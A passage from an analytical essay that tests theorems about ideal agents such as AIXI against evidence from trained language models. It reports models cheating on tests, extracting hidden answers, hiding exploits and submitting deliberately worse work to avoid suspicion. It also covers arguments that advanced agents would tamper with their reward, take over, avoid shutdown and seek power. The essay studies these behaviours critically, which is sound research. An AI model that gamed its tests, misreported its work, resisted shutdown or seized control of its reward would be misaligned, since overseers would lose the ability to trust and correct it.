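Bales points out that the agent's probabilities need restrictions too. In an extreme case, Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors can make AIXI follow almost any policy while it maximizes an ordinary reward. Wyeth describes a subtler case in the comments on *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*. AIXI has to learn how its rewards arise, and giving a bad hypothesis too much initial weight could make it persistently wrong about this. It would still maximize expected reward, but an observer might think it had learned the wrong goal. Wyeth admits that the distinction between goals and beliefs is somewhat fragile here.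 So if a trained system ignores its reward, a defender can still call it a reward maximizer with mistaken beliefs. To rule this out, the defender has to say in advance what the system believes.

The coherence argument does not supply the restrictions, so they have to come from knowledge of AI. Bales suggests studying current training methods, or arguing that successful agents tend to have simple utility functions. A utility function that gives 1 for every chess game won, anywhere and at any time, is simple, but an agent maximizing it would never have won enough, so it would have reasons to acquire resources and survive. But good evidence that a system has such a goal may be more informative than the theorem about expected utility. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as "technically sound" but maintains that it misses an important connection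 between coherence and goals. There may well be such a connection, but it has to be strong enough to exclude the twitching creature.

Sussmann and Zahler complained that social catastrophe models merely restated that sudden changes occur. The complaint would also apply to an argument that an AI will seize control of its reward because it maximizes reward and doing so yields the most reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne go further by giving a reason why the agent's observations cannot teach it that the operator meant something else by the reward.

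### Reward, actions and horizon

The researchers at Gartree decided what to count as "tension". Anyone who applies a theorem about AIXI to a deployed language model has to make similar decisions about three variables.

A deployed language model usually receives no reward. Rewards come during training, when software uses them to adjust the network's weights. For the deployed model, "reward" could mean the score that the training software would have given, the user's approval, or some proxy that the network learned. These meanings lead to different predictions. If a programmer asks for working code, a model that pursues approval might hide a bug they are unlikely to notice, while one that pursues the score of a thorough automatic test would fix it.

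Wyeth acknowledges that trained systems do not yet receive rewards throughout their lifetimes, but expects this to change. Developers want models to keep learning during tasks that last for weeks, which could mean many reward-based updates within one task. They might also show the model its rewards as text. Wyeth treats whether the model would then pursue those rewards as a separate question. An objection based only on how companies currently train models could hold up as poorly over time as the complaint that Zeeman's stock traders lacked rational expectations.

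The action channel is also hard to identify in a real system. AIXI's actions are symbols that pass through a fixed interface, and everything else it does is internal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents with such a boundary "dualistic". A language model may write out its reasoning, save notes to a file and call other programs before it answers. The reasoning is part of its behavior if every token is an action, but part of the agent if only the final answer counts. In the second case, the notes may also be part of the agent, even though another program could edit them. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to state the usual complaints about this boundary exactly and prove that the failures occur, focusing on a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions together with its observations.

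The horizon could be one answer, one task, or the whole time a company runs the model. A longer horizon can change which behavior earns more reward, as in Legg's comparison of two agents. Honest work may be best over one task, while taking control of the reward may be best over a year. An analyst who can choose the horizon after seeing what the model does can therefore explain either behavior.

These choices are less arbitrary during training. The code specifies which outputs receive a reward, how large it is and when an episode ends, so anyone with access can look them up, which nobody could do for the tension in a prison. A claim about how a model behaves in training can therefore have well-defined variables, even if a claim about the same model in use does not.

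### No dates and no sizes

Thom's theorem lets one stretch the axes, so one cannot use it to predict when a market will crash or how far it will fall. The public had expected the mathematics to help explain, predict and even avert disasters, as Szpiro (2006) recalls in *The Crash of Catastrophe Theory*.

Many theorems about ideal agents likewise give no rate of convergence. If a theorem states only that the gap between an agent's performance and the optimum shrinks to zero, it holds whether the gap after t steps is 1/t or 1/log₁₀ t. A gap of 1/t reaches 0.05 after 20 steps, while a gap of 1/log₁₀ t takes 10^20 steps, which is about three million years at a million steps per second.

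Pure prediction is an exception because the theory bounds its total error by the length of the program that generates the data. Hutter notes that no such bound is possible for agents that act. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable agent is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, even in the weak sense, so for any machine engineers can build, there are environments where the gap between its performance and the optimum never closes.

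*How theory can help AI safety* defends theories that do not yield numerical solutions. Its examples still gave engineers strong reasons to pursue or avoid whole categories of work. The essay expresses the hope that studying idealized agents can do the same. For instance, researchers might find a mathematical description of a system that lets people correct it, and engineers could then build a system to fit that description. The essay also cites chaos theory, which can show that a project is impractical.

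This is a good defense of impossibility results, which can stop people from attempting something hopeless. But chaos theory is useful to forecasters partly because it involves a rate. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days. If errors doubled every two years, the same mathematics would hardly matter for predicting next week's weather. Likewise, a warning that sufficiently advanced agents will seize their reward can't guide a company's decisions about its next model without some indication of how advanced is sufficient.

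Wyeth acknowledges this limitation. A commenter objected that AIXI is the wrong model for alignment because it takes the agent's goal as given, whereas the hard problem is whether training produces the intended goal. Wyeth replied that statements about AIXI will hold for real systems only asymptotically, at best, and that the AIXI perspective therefore leads people to think more about controlling AI than about giving it the right values. The founders of AIXI Labs also list open questions about how real agents converge towards AIXI, including how limited computation and model size affect an agent's preference for simple hypotheses.

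### Where the comparison breaks down

Zeeman's prison model was meant to describe a prison, and its surfaces came from data about one. AIXI, by contrast, is a standard that was not fitted to any data, so a trained system that falls short of it does not refute it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes using the ideal predictor as a baseline for understanding where and why real systems deviate from it. This use avoids most of catastrophe theory's faults because it does not assume that real systems resemble the ideal. Using the same standard to forecast how real systems will behave does assume this, and so is open to those faults.

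The largest difference is that developers train systems to get more reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts a network's weights, at least approximately, in directions that raise its average reward. Training therefore has something close to a real potential, the negative of the expected reward, which the weights move to reduce. Wyeth stresses that a growing share of the systems' capabilities comes from this training.

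But arguments from ideal agents require the finished system itself to maximize something when it chooses its actions. A greyhound breeder who keeps only the fastest dogs raises the kennel's average speed, but the dogs are chasing a lure. Training could likewise produce a network that earns reward by pursuing a proxy for it. Selection for reward makes reward-seeking much more plausible than catastrophe theory's potential function for a prison, but it doesn't establish that the network seeks reward.

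AI researchers also stated some of their conclusions before there were systems to test them on. The Gartree researchers built their model after the disturbances and could choose variables that fit what had happened. Dewey's 2011 result about agents that replace their human users could not have been adjusted to fit the language models of the 2020s, in which many examples of reward hacking have since been observed. A prediction made in advance is better evidence than a model fitted afterwards, provided that someone also counts the predictions that fail. Wyeth mentions two expectations that have not worked out as theorists imagined. AI has so far contributed to its own improvement mainly by speeding up software engineering, with little sign of agents rewriting themselves. A related problem from logic, how an agent can trust its successor's proofs, has not mattered in the way theorists expected.

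In a general defense of AIXI published in 2026, Wyeth argues that all theory idealizes and that AIXI does so at about the right level of detail. AIXI combines learned prediction with a search for reward, and it treats humans as an ordinary part of the environment, so their values are not easy to locate. Even someone who could inspect all of its hypotheses could not reliably work out what they mean. Pretrained networks also make predictions in ways that are hard to interpret, and developers then train them with rewards. Wyeth concedes that this second stage produces a policy with no visible planning step, so people may be able to inspect less of a real system's reasoning than AIXI suggests. Wyeth also discloses career incentives that may favor a positive view of AIXI.

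This is a reasonable case for choosing AIXI's variables over those of rival theories, but it does not show that a trained system maximizes any of them. Wyeth provisionally takes what AIXI Labs calls the modest stance, that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problems of aligning a superintelligence. Thom made a similar retreat when he gave up prediction and kept catastrophe theory as a way to classify situations. Unlike Thom, AIXI Labs plans to apply its strongest ideas to agents based on language models, where experiments could show them to be wrong.

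Some advocates already state their linking assumptions clearly enough for critics to dispute them one at a time. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, a follow-up to the 2022 reward paper, assigns a probability to each of the six assumptions from which that paper derives a catastrophe. Zeeman gave his readers no comparable list for the prison model. The follow-up's overall estimate is sensitive to the six probabilities. If the assumptions were independent, each would need a probability of about 84% for all six to hold 35% of the time.

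### Questions to ask of a limit result

The comparison suggests seven questions for anyone who meets a theorem about an ideal agent and a conclusion about a real one.

1. What does the theorem assume about the agent, and what evidence is there that the real system meets each assumption? The evidence has to come from the system or from how people built it.
2. What behavior would count against the conclusion? If a suitable utility function or set of beliefs could accommodate anything the system does, the conclusion predicts nothing.
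3. What are the reward, the actions and the horizon in the real system, and did someone fix them before looking at its behavior?
4. Does the result hold for every universal machine, or only for some? If only for some, why should the real system's starting assumptions resemble those?
5. How large is the effect for an agent with finite data and computation? Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, blamed the ideal of perfect rationality for a wide gap between theory and practice, and tried out their alternative on a model of a mail-sorting facility, where the machine has to decide in time. A warning can be worth investigating without an answer to this question, but a safety guarantee needs one.
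6. Does the conclusion survive if the system only roughly meets the assumptions? Some properties change gradually as an agent departs from the ideal, while others disappear at once.
7. How much does the theorem add to its assumptions? If the evidence that a system pursues reward already includes cases of it tampering with the reward, the theorem may add little to the forecast. It adds more if it shows that the tampering will continue under a remedy that nobody has tried yet.

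## Reward maximizers that take control of their reward

The delusion box is the simplest setting for the reward argument. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) places this imaginary device between an agent and the rest of its environment. Each turn, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a small program, and the box runs the program on the environment's output before it reaches the agent. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to turn every reward into 1, the maximum.

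Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan as AIXI does but maximize different things.

- A reinforcement-learning agent, such as AIXI, maximizes reward. It uses the box to set its reward to 1 and leaves its other observations alone, so it can still see the world.
- A goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations match a goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. It uses the box to show itself the right observations. If reaching the goal honestly takes 20 steps and the box can display the observations in 10, a probability of one in a thousand that the box exists is enough.
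- A prediction-seeking agent gets utility for predicting its next observation. It programs the box to output something easy to predict.
- A knowledge-seeking agent gets utility for ruling out hypotheses about its environment. It avoids constant use of the box, because the output of a program it wrote itself teaches it nothing.

A short calculation shows why the reinforcement-learning agent would use the box. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects from honest work if the box exists. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Honest work gives at most Pr + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward of 1 in every world without a box. The box is therefore the better choice whenever P is above 1/(2 − r). If honest work earns 0.5 per step, the agent will use the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. If honest work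 earns 0.8, the figure is 83%.

A bounded agent could do this calculation. But P has to be able to rise, and Ring and Orseau assume the agent has already explored enough for that. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior might never try the box.

Dewey's result from the same year concerns agents that replace the people who reward them, and it does not depend on a special device. Muehlhauser and Hibbard summarize it as covering any part of the environment that generates the rewards.

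Ring and Orseau explain why an agent that set its reward to 1 would keep acting rather than become useless but harmless. In the second half of their paper, the environment can rewrite the agent's program, so the agent can in effect die. In a simplified case where only a change to its program can end the stream of 1s, the best policy for a reward maximizer is the same as for an agent whose only task is to survive. This connects reward tampering to the theorems on power-seeking.

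### Two explanations of the same rewards

The delusion box gives the agent a means of tampering. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in 2022 that an advanced agent would look for one. They began by assuming away the difficulty of measuring what people want. In Cohen and Hutter's version for a general audience, republished by The Decoder, a magic box correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

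The agent's reward could equal the number on the box (the world hypothesis) or the number the camera sees (the signal hypothesis). Both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen, because the two numbers have always been the same. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the world hypothesis, and from then on the agent tries to maximize the number the camera sees.

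The same reasoning applies to ordinary sensors. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a smile. Such an agent might glue a photograph of a smiling person to the lens.

Running the paper test during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count may not solve the problem. Cohen explains why in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. The operators need some way to mark a reward as invalid, such as a button. The signal hypothesis then becomes "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which fits the new data as well as the world hypothesis does. Cohen thinks that enough such complications might make the signal hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider, and would like someone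 to investigate.

According to this argument, the agent would take over because anything less would fail. If it only covered its camera, people would notice and switch it off, and it would lose the reward it could have collected over the next million years. Even an agent with a 99.9999% chance of keeping its camera secure could gain a little expected reward by raising that chance to 99.99999%, so it would keep using energy to defend against comets and people.

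Cohen, Hutter and Osborne rely on six assumptions, and none of them requires unlimited computation.

| Assumption | What a bounded agent would need | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent forms good hypotheses about where its reward comes from | Roughly human ability | Narrow tasks that an agent can do well without working out its goal |
| It plans rationally and sees the value of information | Good approximate planning | Agents designed to assume the worst about untried actions |
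| It does not find the world hypothesis far more plausible from the start | Suitable starting beliefs | A chess program |
| Testing is cheap | A safe way to experiment | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
| Some available course of action would give it control of its reward | Enough freedom to act | Agents sealed off from the outside world |
| It beats weaker opponents when winning is possible | An advantage over the people who resist it | Agents no more capable than those people |

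Whether a reward maximizer tries to take control of its reward depends heavily on its starting beliefs. For a chess program, "winning gives reward" is a simple hypothesis. The alternative, that the program is on a planet called Earth where a computer judges its games and could be made to judge them wrongly, is so much more complex that a rational agent would not use a move to test it. For an agent that already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras to do its job, the hypothesis that reward is the signal itself adds little complexity.

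### When tampering is worth more

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.8 per step for honest work. Gaining secure control of the reward signal takes 1,000 steps, during which the agent earns nothing, and then it earns 1 per step. If the attempt fails, the operators switch the agent off and it earns nothing more. The expected totals depend on how many steps the agent cares about and how likely the attempt is to succeed.

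| Steps the agent cares about | Honest work | Tampering, 95% chance of success | Tampering, 70% chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,800 | 2,800 |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 8,550 | 6,300 |
| 100,000 | 80,000 | 94,050 | 69,300 |

With a 95% chance of success, tampering becomes the better plan at about 6,300 steps. With a 70% chance, it never does, because honest work yields more reward per step than a 70% chance of a reward of 1. An agent can therefore work honestly for years and then, without any change in its goal, start tampering once it becomes capable enough. Raising the reward for honest work to 0.96 would deter an agent with a 95% chance of success, but not one with a 99% chance and a long horizon.

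On the same figures, an agent that cares about 10,000 steps gains 550 if it learns that the signal hypothesis is true and acts on it. If the paper test takes the place of one step of honest work, it is worth running whenever the agent gives the hypothesis a probability above about one in 700. If the probability is one in a million, which is closer to the chess program's position, the agent should skip the test and keep working.

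### Turner's objection

The agents discussed so far choose their actions to maximize reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that we should not expect training to produce such an agent. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without a completed task over a completed task without reward. Turner accepts that AIXI is a reward optimizer and would kill everyone to secure its reward, unless the reward were something like a constant. But Turner knows of no reason to think that real systems approach AIXI as training improves them.

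The objection is that, in the methods Turner mainly has in mind, the training software uses reward to adjust the network, making the computations that led to the reward more likely in similar situations. The network may not represent reward at all. Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens habits such as "if there is trash in view, grab it". The robot may later work out what the button does, but it made none of its rewarded decisions in order to get the button pressed, so training has not strengthened that aim. If the robot cares about collecting trash, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead.

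The button may still be unsafe. Turner quotes Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, as saying that such a robot would probably want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values. In that case, the robot would interfere with the reward process without wanting reward.

Turner also responds to the argument that trained agents must seek reward because training selects for getting it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't organize their lives around doing so. Turner thinks the standard convergence theorems don't support the argument either, because they guarantee a policy that is optimal for reward only under conditions that real agents don't meet.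 One such condition is trying every action, which would soon lead a robot to destroy itself.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who infers reward-seeking from the definition of reinforcement learning. It is incomplete as a forecast about language models because, as Turner noted at the time, he had not yet analyzed systems that first learn from a large body of text. The trash robot starts training with no concept of a reward button, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about rewards, tests and graders when its reinforcement learning begins. A thought like "the grader will check this" can therefore occur early, and training can strengthen it.

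### Replies from Cohen and Wyeth

Cohen's reply to Turner avoids the word "reward". Cohen describes an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games. The agent has to find out what counts as success in each game, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. That observation reaches the agent through a physical channel, which it can interfere with. Cohen thinks "it just wants to win at chess" and "it is convinced that only winning gives reward" describe the same agent, which would need an enormous built-in bias towards one hypothesis. Cohen also doubts that a system could be far better than any person at maximizing reward without trying to maximize it.

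The reply is right that an agent with changing tasks has to learn its goals from observations, but it can do so without wanting to control them. A shopper learns what to buy from a list and has no wish to alter it, because the shopper takes the list as evidence of what someone at home wants. Cohen would say that the shopper has the strong bias in question. So the dispute with Turner is largely about whether training gives networks such a bias, which neither the 2022 argument nor Turner's essay can settle.

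Cohen replies that evolution is a slow and clumsy optimizer. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world can test a policy on imagined situations before they occur. This makes evolution a weaker precedent for Turner's argument, though current training also leaves many situations untried.

The argument continued in 2026 in the comments on *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*. Wyeth described the risk that a system has learned a proxy for reward, and two ways a system that had pursued reward in training might later stop. Its rewards might no longer arrive in the same way once it is in use. Or it might reflect on its own nature and stop caring about reward, but act as if it still cared until it had a chance to strike. Discussions with Cohen had made Wyeth less worried about such reflection and about proxies. Wyeth asked why a change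 of date would break a system's goals but not its abilities. A later commenter, apparently Cohen, pointed out that researchers first conceived of this kind of misalignment within the AIXI framework, but doubted that it is likely in highly advanced agents.

In some experiments, agents have stayed capable in a new setting but pursued the wrong goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run to the right. When the coin is moved, an agent like this can still play skillfully, but it runs past the coin. Discussing a similar example in the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen guesses that in some of these experiments the agent can't see its rewards in the new setting. A more advanced agent that could see them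 would try one interpretation, notice the result and correct itself. This seems plausible for systems that keep learning from visible rewards while in use, but today's language models mostly don't learn this way.

### Cheating on tests

Trained systems exploit the way people score them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. OpenAI had to approve METR's published account. The evaluation used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does.

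The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate could exceed 270 hours if the cheating were treated differently, and that METR trusts none of these figures. The model had exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done.

The problem occurs in more than one model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) assessed several companies' agents and found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. Some agents searched for hidden test cases, and others wrote exploits that modified themselves. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that write the expected answers directly into their programs or attack the tests themselves, sometimes while quoting the instruction not to. It also cites Thaman's finding that the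 model writes out a rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes.

Most of this is reward hacking. Attacking the tests comes closer to reward tampering, because the tests produce the score. Neither necessarily shows that a model wants reward. METR's evaluations don't update the model's weights, so GPT-5.6 Sol gained no training reward by cheating on them. It may have been trying to satisfy a grader, or it may have carried over habits that were rewarded in training. As an example of such a habit, Højmark and colleagues describe a model that adds a "skip this test" marker to every difficult test without considering who is scoring. The written rationales don't settle whether models want reward either, since Thaman takes them to suggest that models often regard an exploit as a legitimate solution.

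In Anthropic research from November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that a model that learns to cheat openly for reward also behaves worse on prompts quite unlike those in its training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence that models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from the task. It adds that inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions permit the cheat, only partly prevents the spread. This spread is hard to explain if the model has learned only a narrow habit, but a model can behave badly in many ways without aiming at reward in any of them.

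For a closer view of training, Højmark and colleagues draw on three of Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. The Claude Opus 4.8 card describes a monitor that reads the network's internal activity and finds awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The Claude Fable 5 card reports that the model increasingly tracks whether it can exploit its environment for reward, and that this can affect its behavior. The Claude Mythos card describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score would look suspicious. The model took into account the people who might check its work, as Cohen's agent would, but this is a single incident.

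### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend and one whose goal is a high score will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research distinguished between the two by changing what models believe the grader rewards.

The researchers wrote synthetic news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. In one set of documents, graders reward one way of writing a loop in a program while users want another. A second set reverses these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set, gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each wrote the loop that graders reward in the first set. If the first copy does so in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the "grader gap" is 50 points. A model that ignores graders would have a gap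 of zero or below.

If the documents mentioned only the grader, the model might infer that users wanted the same thing and write the loop for their sake. Setting the grader against another party rules out this simpler explanation. Training the model to hold the belief, instead of stating it in the prompt, also makes the test harder to recognize. When the researchers stated the preferences openly, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

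They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap tended to grow during training. Gaps between other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the models were not simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish. When the documents said that graders reward finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, a late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time. With the preferences reversed, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Reinforcement learning widened the gap between the two conditions from 16 to 78 percentage points.

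The method also gave sensible results on models whose aims the researchers had some reason to know. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please users, graders and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, each version showed the largest gap in favor of the party it was trained to please. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had separately trained gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards, which raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less in Kimi K2.5, which had learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

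These results count against Turner's forecast, because ordinary reinforcement learning made o3 more responsive to what it believed about its grader, without anyone asking for that. They don't quite show a reward optimizer by Turner's definition, because the 87% figure comes from a condition in which the model got the reward by completing the task. The reversed condition is closer, since the late version usually gave up the task for the grader's approval. But so did the early version, and the researchers suspect that both had become more honest because of documents about promises. The trend also varied between evaluations, and the models had not yet had the safety training that the versions released to users receive.

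### Approval, signal and horizon

Of the six assumptions in the 2022 argument, the experiments most directly support the one about forming hypotheses. In one transcript, which the researchers chose for its clarity, the user asks o3 for an odd number while a stray block of data mentions a grader that rewards even ones. The model works out which answer the grader would reward and gives 4. The results also suggest that o3's training did not leave it with the kind of overwhelming bias that limits a chess program to the board.

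But o3 followed the grader's preferences and did not try to replace the grader. In Cohen's terms, the grader's approval is one of many possible targets between the state of the world and the number in the computer's memory. A system could aim for approval without aiming for a forged score. The experiments can't distinguish a system that aims for approval from one that aims for a high score, because approval and high scores always came together.

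The agent's time horizon matters just as much. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, the classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode, which for a coding model may be a single task. The essay describes similar aims that are about as plausible, such as having training reinforce each action, or being deployed regardless of reward. Showing that a model cares about its grader would not establish which of these aims it has. If it cares only about the current task, it is in the top row of the table of expected rewards, where a takeover earns nothing. A model that wants to stay in use for years has a reason to plan further ahead, but it might pass up a reward that would put its deployment at risk.

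Cohen said on the Hear This Idea podcast that the argument probably doesn't apply to agents too weak to take over, because people would switch them off if they did anything that looked bad. Such an agent, if it met every other assumption, would do honest work and wait. Good behavior from current models is therefore little evidence against the argument. Frequent cheating that testers can detect, however, doesn't look like the patient strategy the argument predicts. Researchers could learn more from a safe version of the paper test, in which they give a model a score file it can edit, across many kinds of task, and record how often it edits the file and leaves the work undone.

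## Power-seeking in optimal policies

An agent that has taken control of its reward must keep running to continue receiving it. In 2008 Omohundro argued that agents with almost any goal have similar reasons to survive, and in 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general idea instrumental convergence. On this view, agents with different goals will all try to stay in operation, keep their present goals and gather resources, because these help achieve almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019).

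"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" studies a different kind of agent from AIXI. The agent's environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. It follows an optimal policy from the start, as if it already knew what every action does. The theory uses no universal prior, so the choice of universal machine doesn't matter. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The theorist doesn't know which reward function the agent has, and the theorems describe what optimal agents would do under most of the functions they might have.

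### Three end states against one

Suppose an agent has two moves. One shuts it down for good, and the other lets it choose one of three states to stay in forever. The agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the reward of the end state matters. If we draw rewards for shutdown and the three other states independently from one continuous distribution, each of the four has a 1/4 chance of getting the highest. The second move therefore leads to the best end state with probability 3/4, whichever continuous distribution we use. If the second move offered nine states instead of three, the probability would be 9/10.

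In this calculation, shutdown is as likely to be the best end state as A is. The agent usually avoids shutdown because there are three other end states and only one in which it is shut down.

The calculation also depends on drawing the rewards independently. If A, B and C always had equal rewards, perhaps because the agent cared only about whether it was running, the probability would drop to 1/2.

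The general theorem applies to any reward function, without assuming that rewards are independent. It concerns all the ways of reassigning the function's rewards among the states. If the rewards of the four end states are 10, 5, 2 and 1, there are 24 assignments. Six give the 10 to shutdown, and the other 18 make the second move optimal. In general, suppose the long-run options after move A include a copy of those after move B, meaning the same pattern of states under different labels, and the two sets don't overlap. Then for every reward function, at least as many reassignments favor A as favor B. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximizing average reward will tend to avoid shutdown in any environment where they could settle in several other states instead.

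This is a count of permutations. Turning it into a probability requires the further assumption that the permutations are about equally likely, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some may be more likely than others. If a designer's method always gives A, B and C equal rewards and shutdown a higher one, three of the four permutations still favor the second move, as the theorem states, but the designer will never produce any of those three.

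### Power and its detours

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

```
POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]
```

R(s) is the reward of state s, V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, and γ is the factor that multiplies the weight on reward at each step. The average is over the possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent gets for being in s, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. The state where the agent chooses among A, B and C has a power of 3/4, which is the expected highest of three draws.

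That figure equals the earlier probability, but power and the probability of being optimal can differ, because power measures how well the agent does on average, while the probability measures only how often a move is best. In an example from Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), moving to a state with a power of 3/4 is optimal with probability 1/3, while moving to a state with a power of 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3.

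Keeping options open may not be optimal. Suppose a car is on a one-way street with four parking places, the last of which shuts it down. The car can stay where it is or drive on, but it can never turn back. Staying at the first place keeps all four within reach. But if the rewards are drawn independently, the best place is further along with probability 3/4, so the optimal policy usually gives up an option by driving on. From the second place, it drives on with probability 2/3. The definition of power therefore does not guarantee that seeking it is optimal, and anyone applying the theorems has to check that the environment has the right structure.

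### Agents that are not optimal

Real systems don't follow optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a much weaker condition. It covers any procedure that makes a choice based on some setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is "retargetable" from shutdown to the other end states if, whenever a setting makes it choose shutdown, rearranging that setting in some fixed way makes it choose one of the others. If there are n such rearrangements and they never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many permutations of the setting result in another end state as result in shutdown. In the example, swapping the reward of shutdown with that of A, B or C gives n = 3, which gives the ratio of 18 to 6. The earlier theorem guaranteed only that the ratio was at least one to one.

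The condition covers a simple learner that tries actions, estimates their rewards and picks the action with the highest estimate. It also covers a procedure that ignores its setting and picks an end state at random. This procedure avoids shutdown 3/4 of the time, so by this standard it has a tendency to seek power. The theorem thus applies to far more systems than the original did, but it no longer implies that they are pursuing anything.

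The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that chooses shutdown under every setting, because that procedure isn't retargetable, or to a system too weak to find the alternatives. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learning algorithm DQN never got out of the first room, so no choice of reward for objects elsewhere could send it there. Go-Explore explores much better and can reach those objects, so changing the reward can redirect it towards them. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because people value methods that they can direct at many tasks. That seems right for tasks, but a company could also try to train a system to take on any job and still shut down on command. The theorem doesn't determine whether that training would succeed.

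They also conjecture that the tendency carries over from the limit to finite agents. Under mild conditions, they expect a procedure whose choices converge to those of a procedure with the tendency to show it too after some finite number of steps. A proof would answer one common objection to limit results, but would not necessarily give the number of steps.

Turner had become more cautious about what such results imply. A footnote in the 2022 paper says that trained networks may not be best understood as optimizing their reward function, as Turner argued at length in *Reward is not the optimization target*. The paper states that its results do not prove that people will build unaligned AI that seeks power over the world. It lists cases in which the results would not apply, such as an AI whose decisions aren't retargetable, or would not be concerning, such as an AI whose aims match people's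 interests. Even an aligned robot mapmaker, for example, should keep itself from being deactivated in the middle of its work.

### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, take the training process into account. They assume that an agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function, and that its behavior during training is optimal for that goal. Usually, many goals meet this condition. For example, the training behavior of the game-playing agent that ran past the coin was optimal both for getting the coin and for reaching the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar then assume that training picks one of the compatible goals at random.

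The agent next reaches a new state from which it can never return to any state it visited in training. It can shut down there or go on to other unfamiliar states. Training never tested the rewards of unfamiliar states, so permuting those rewards gives another goal that fits the training equally well. If the agent can reach n states that it can keep revisiting, at least n/(n + 1) of these goals lead it to avoid shutdown, which is again 3/4 when n is three.

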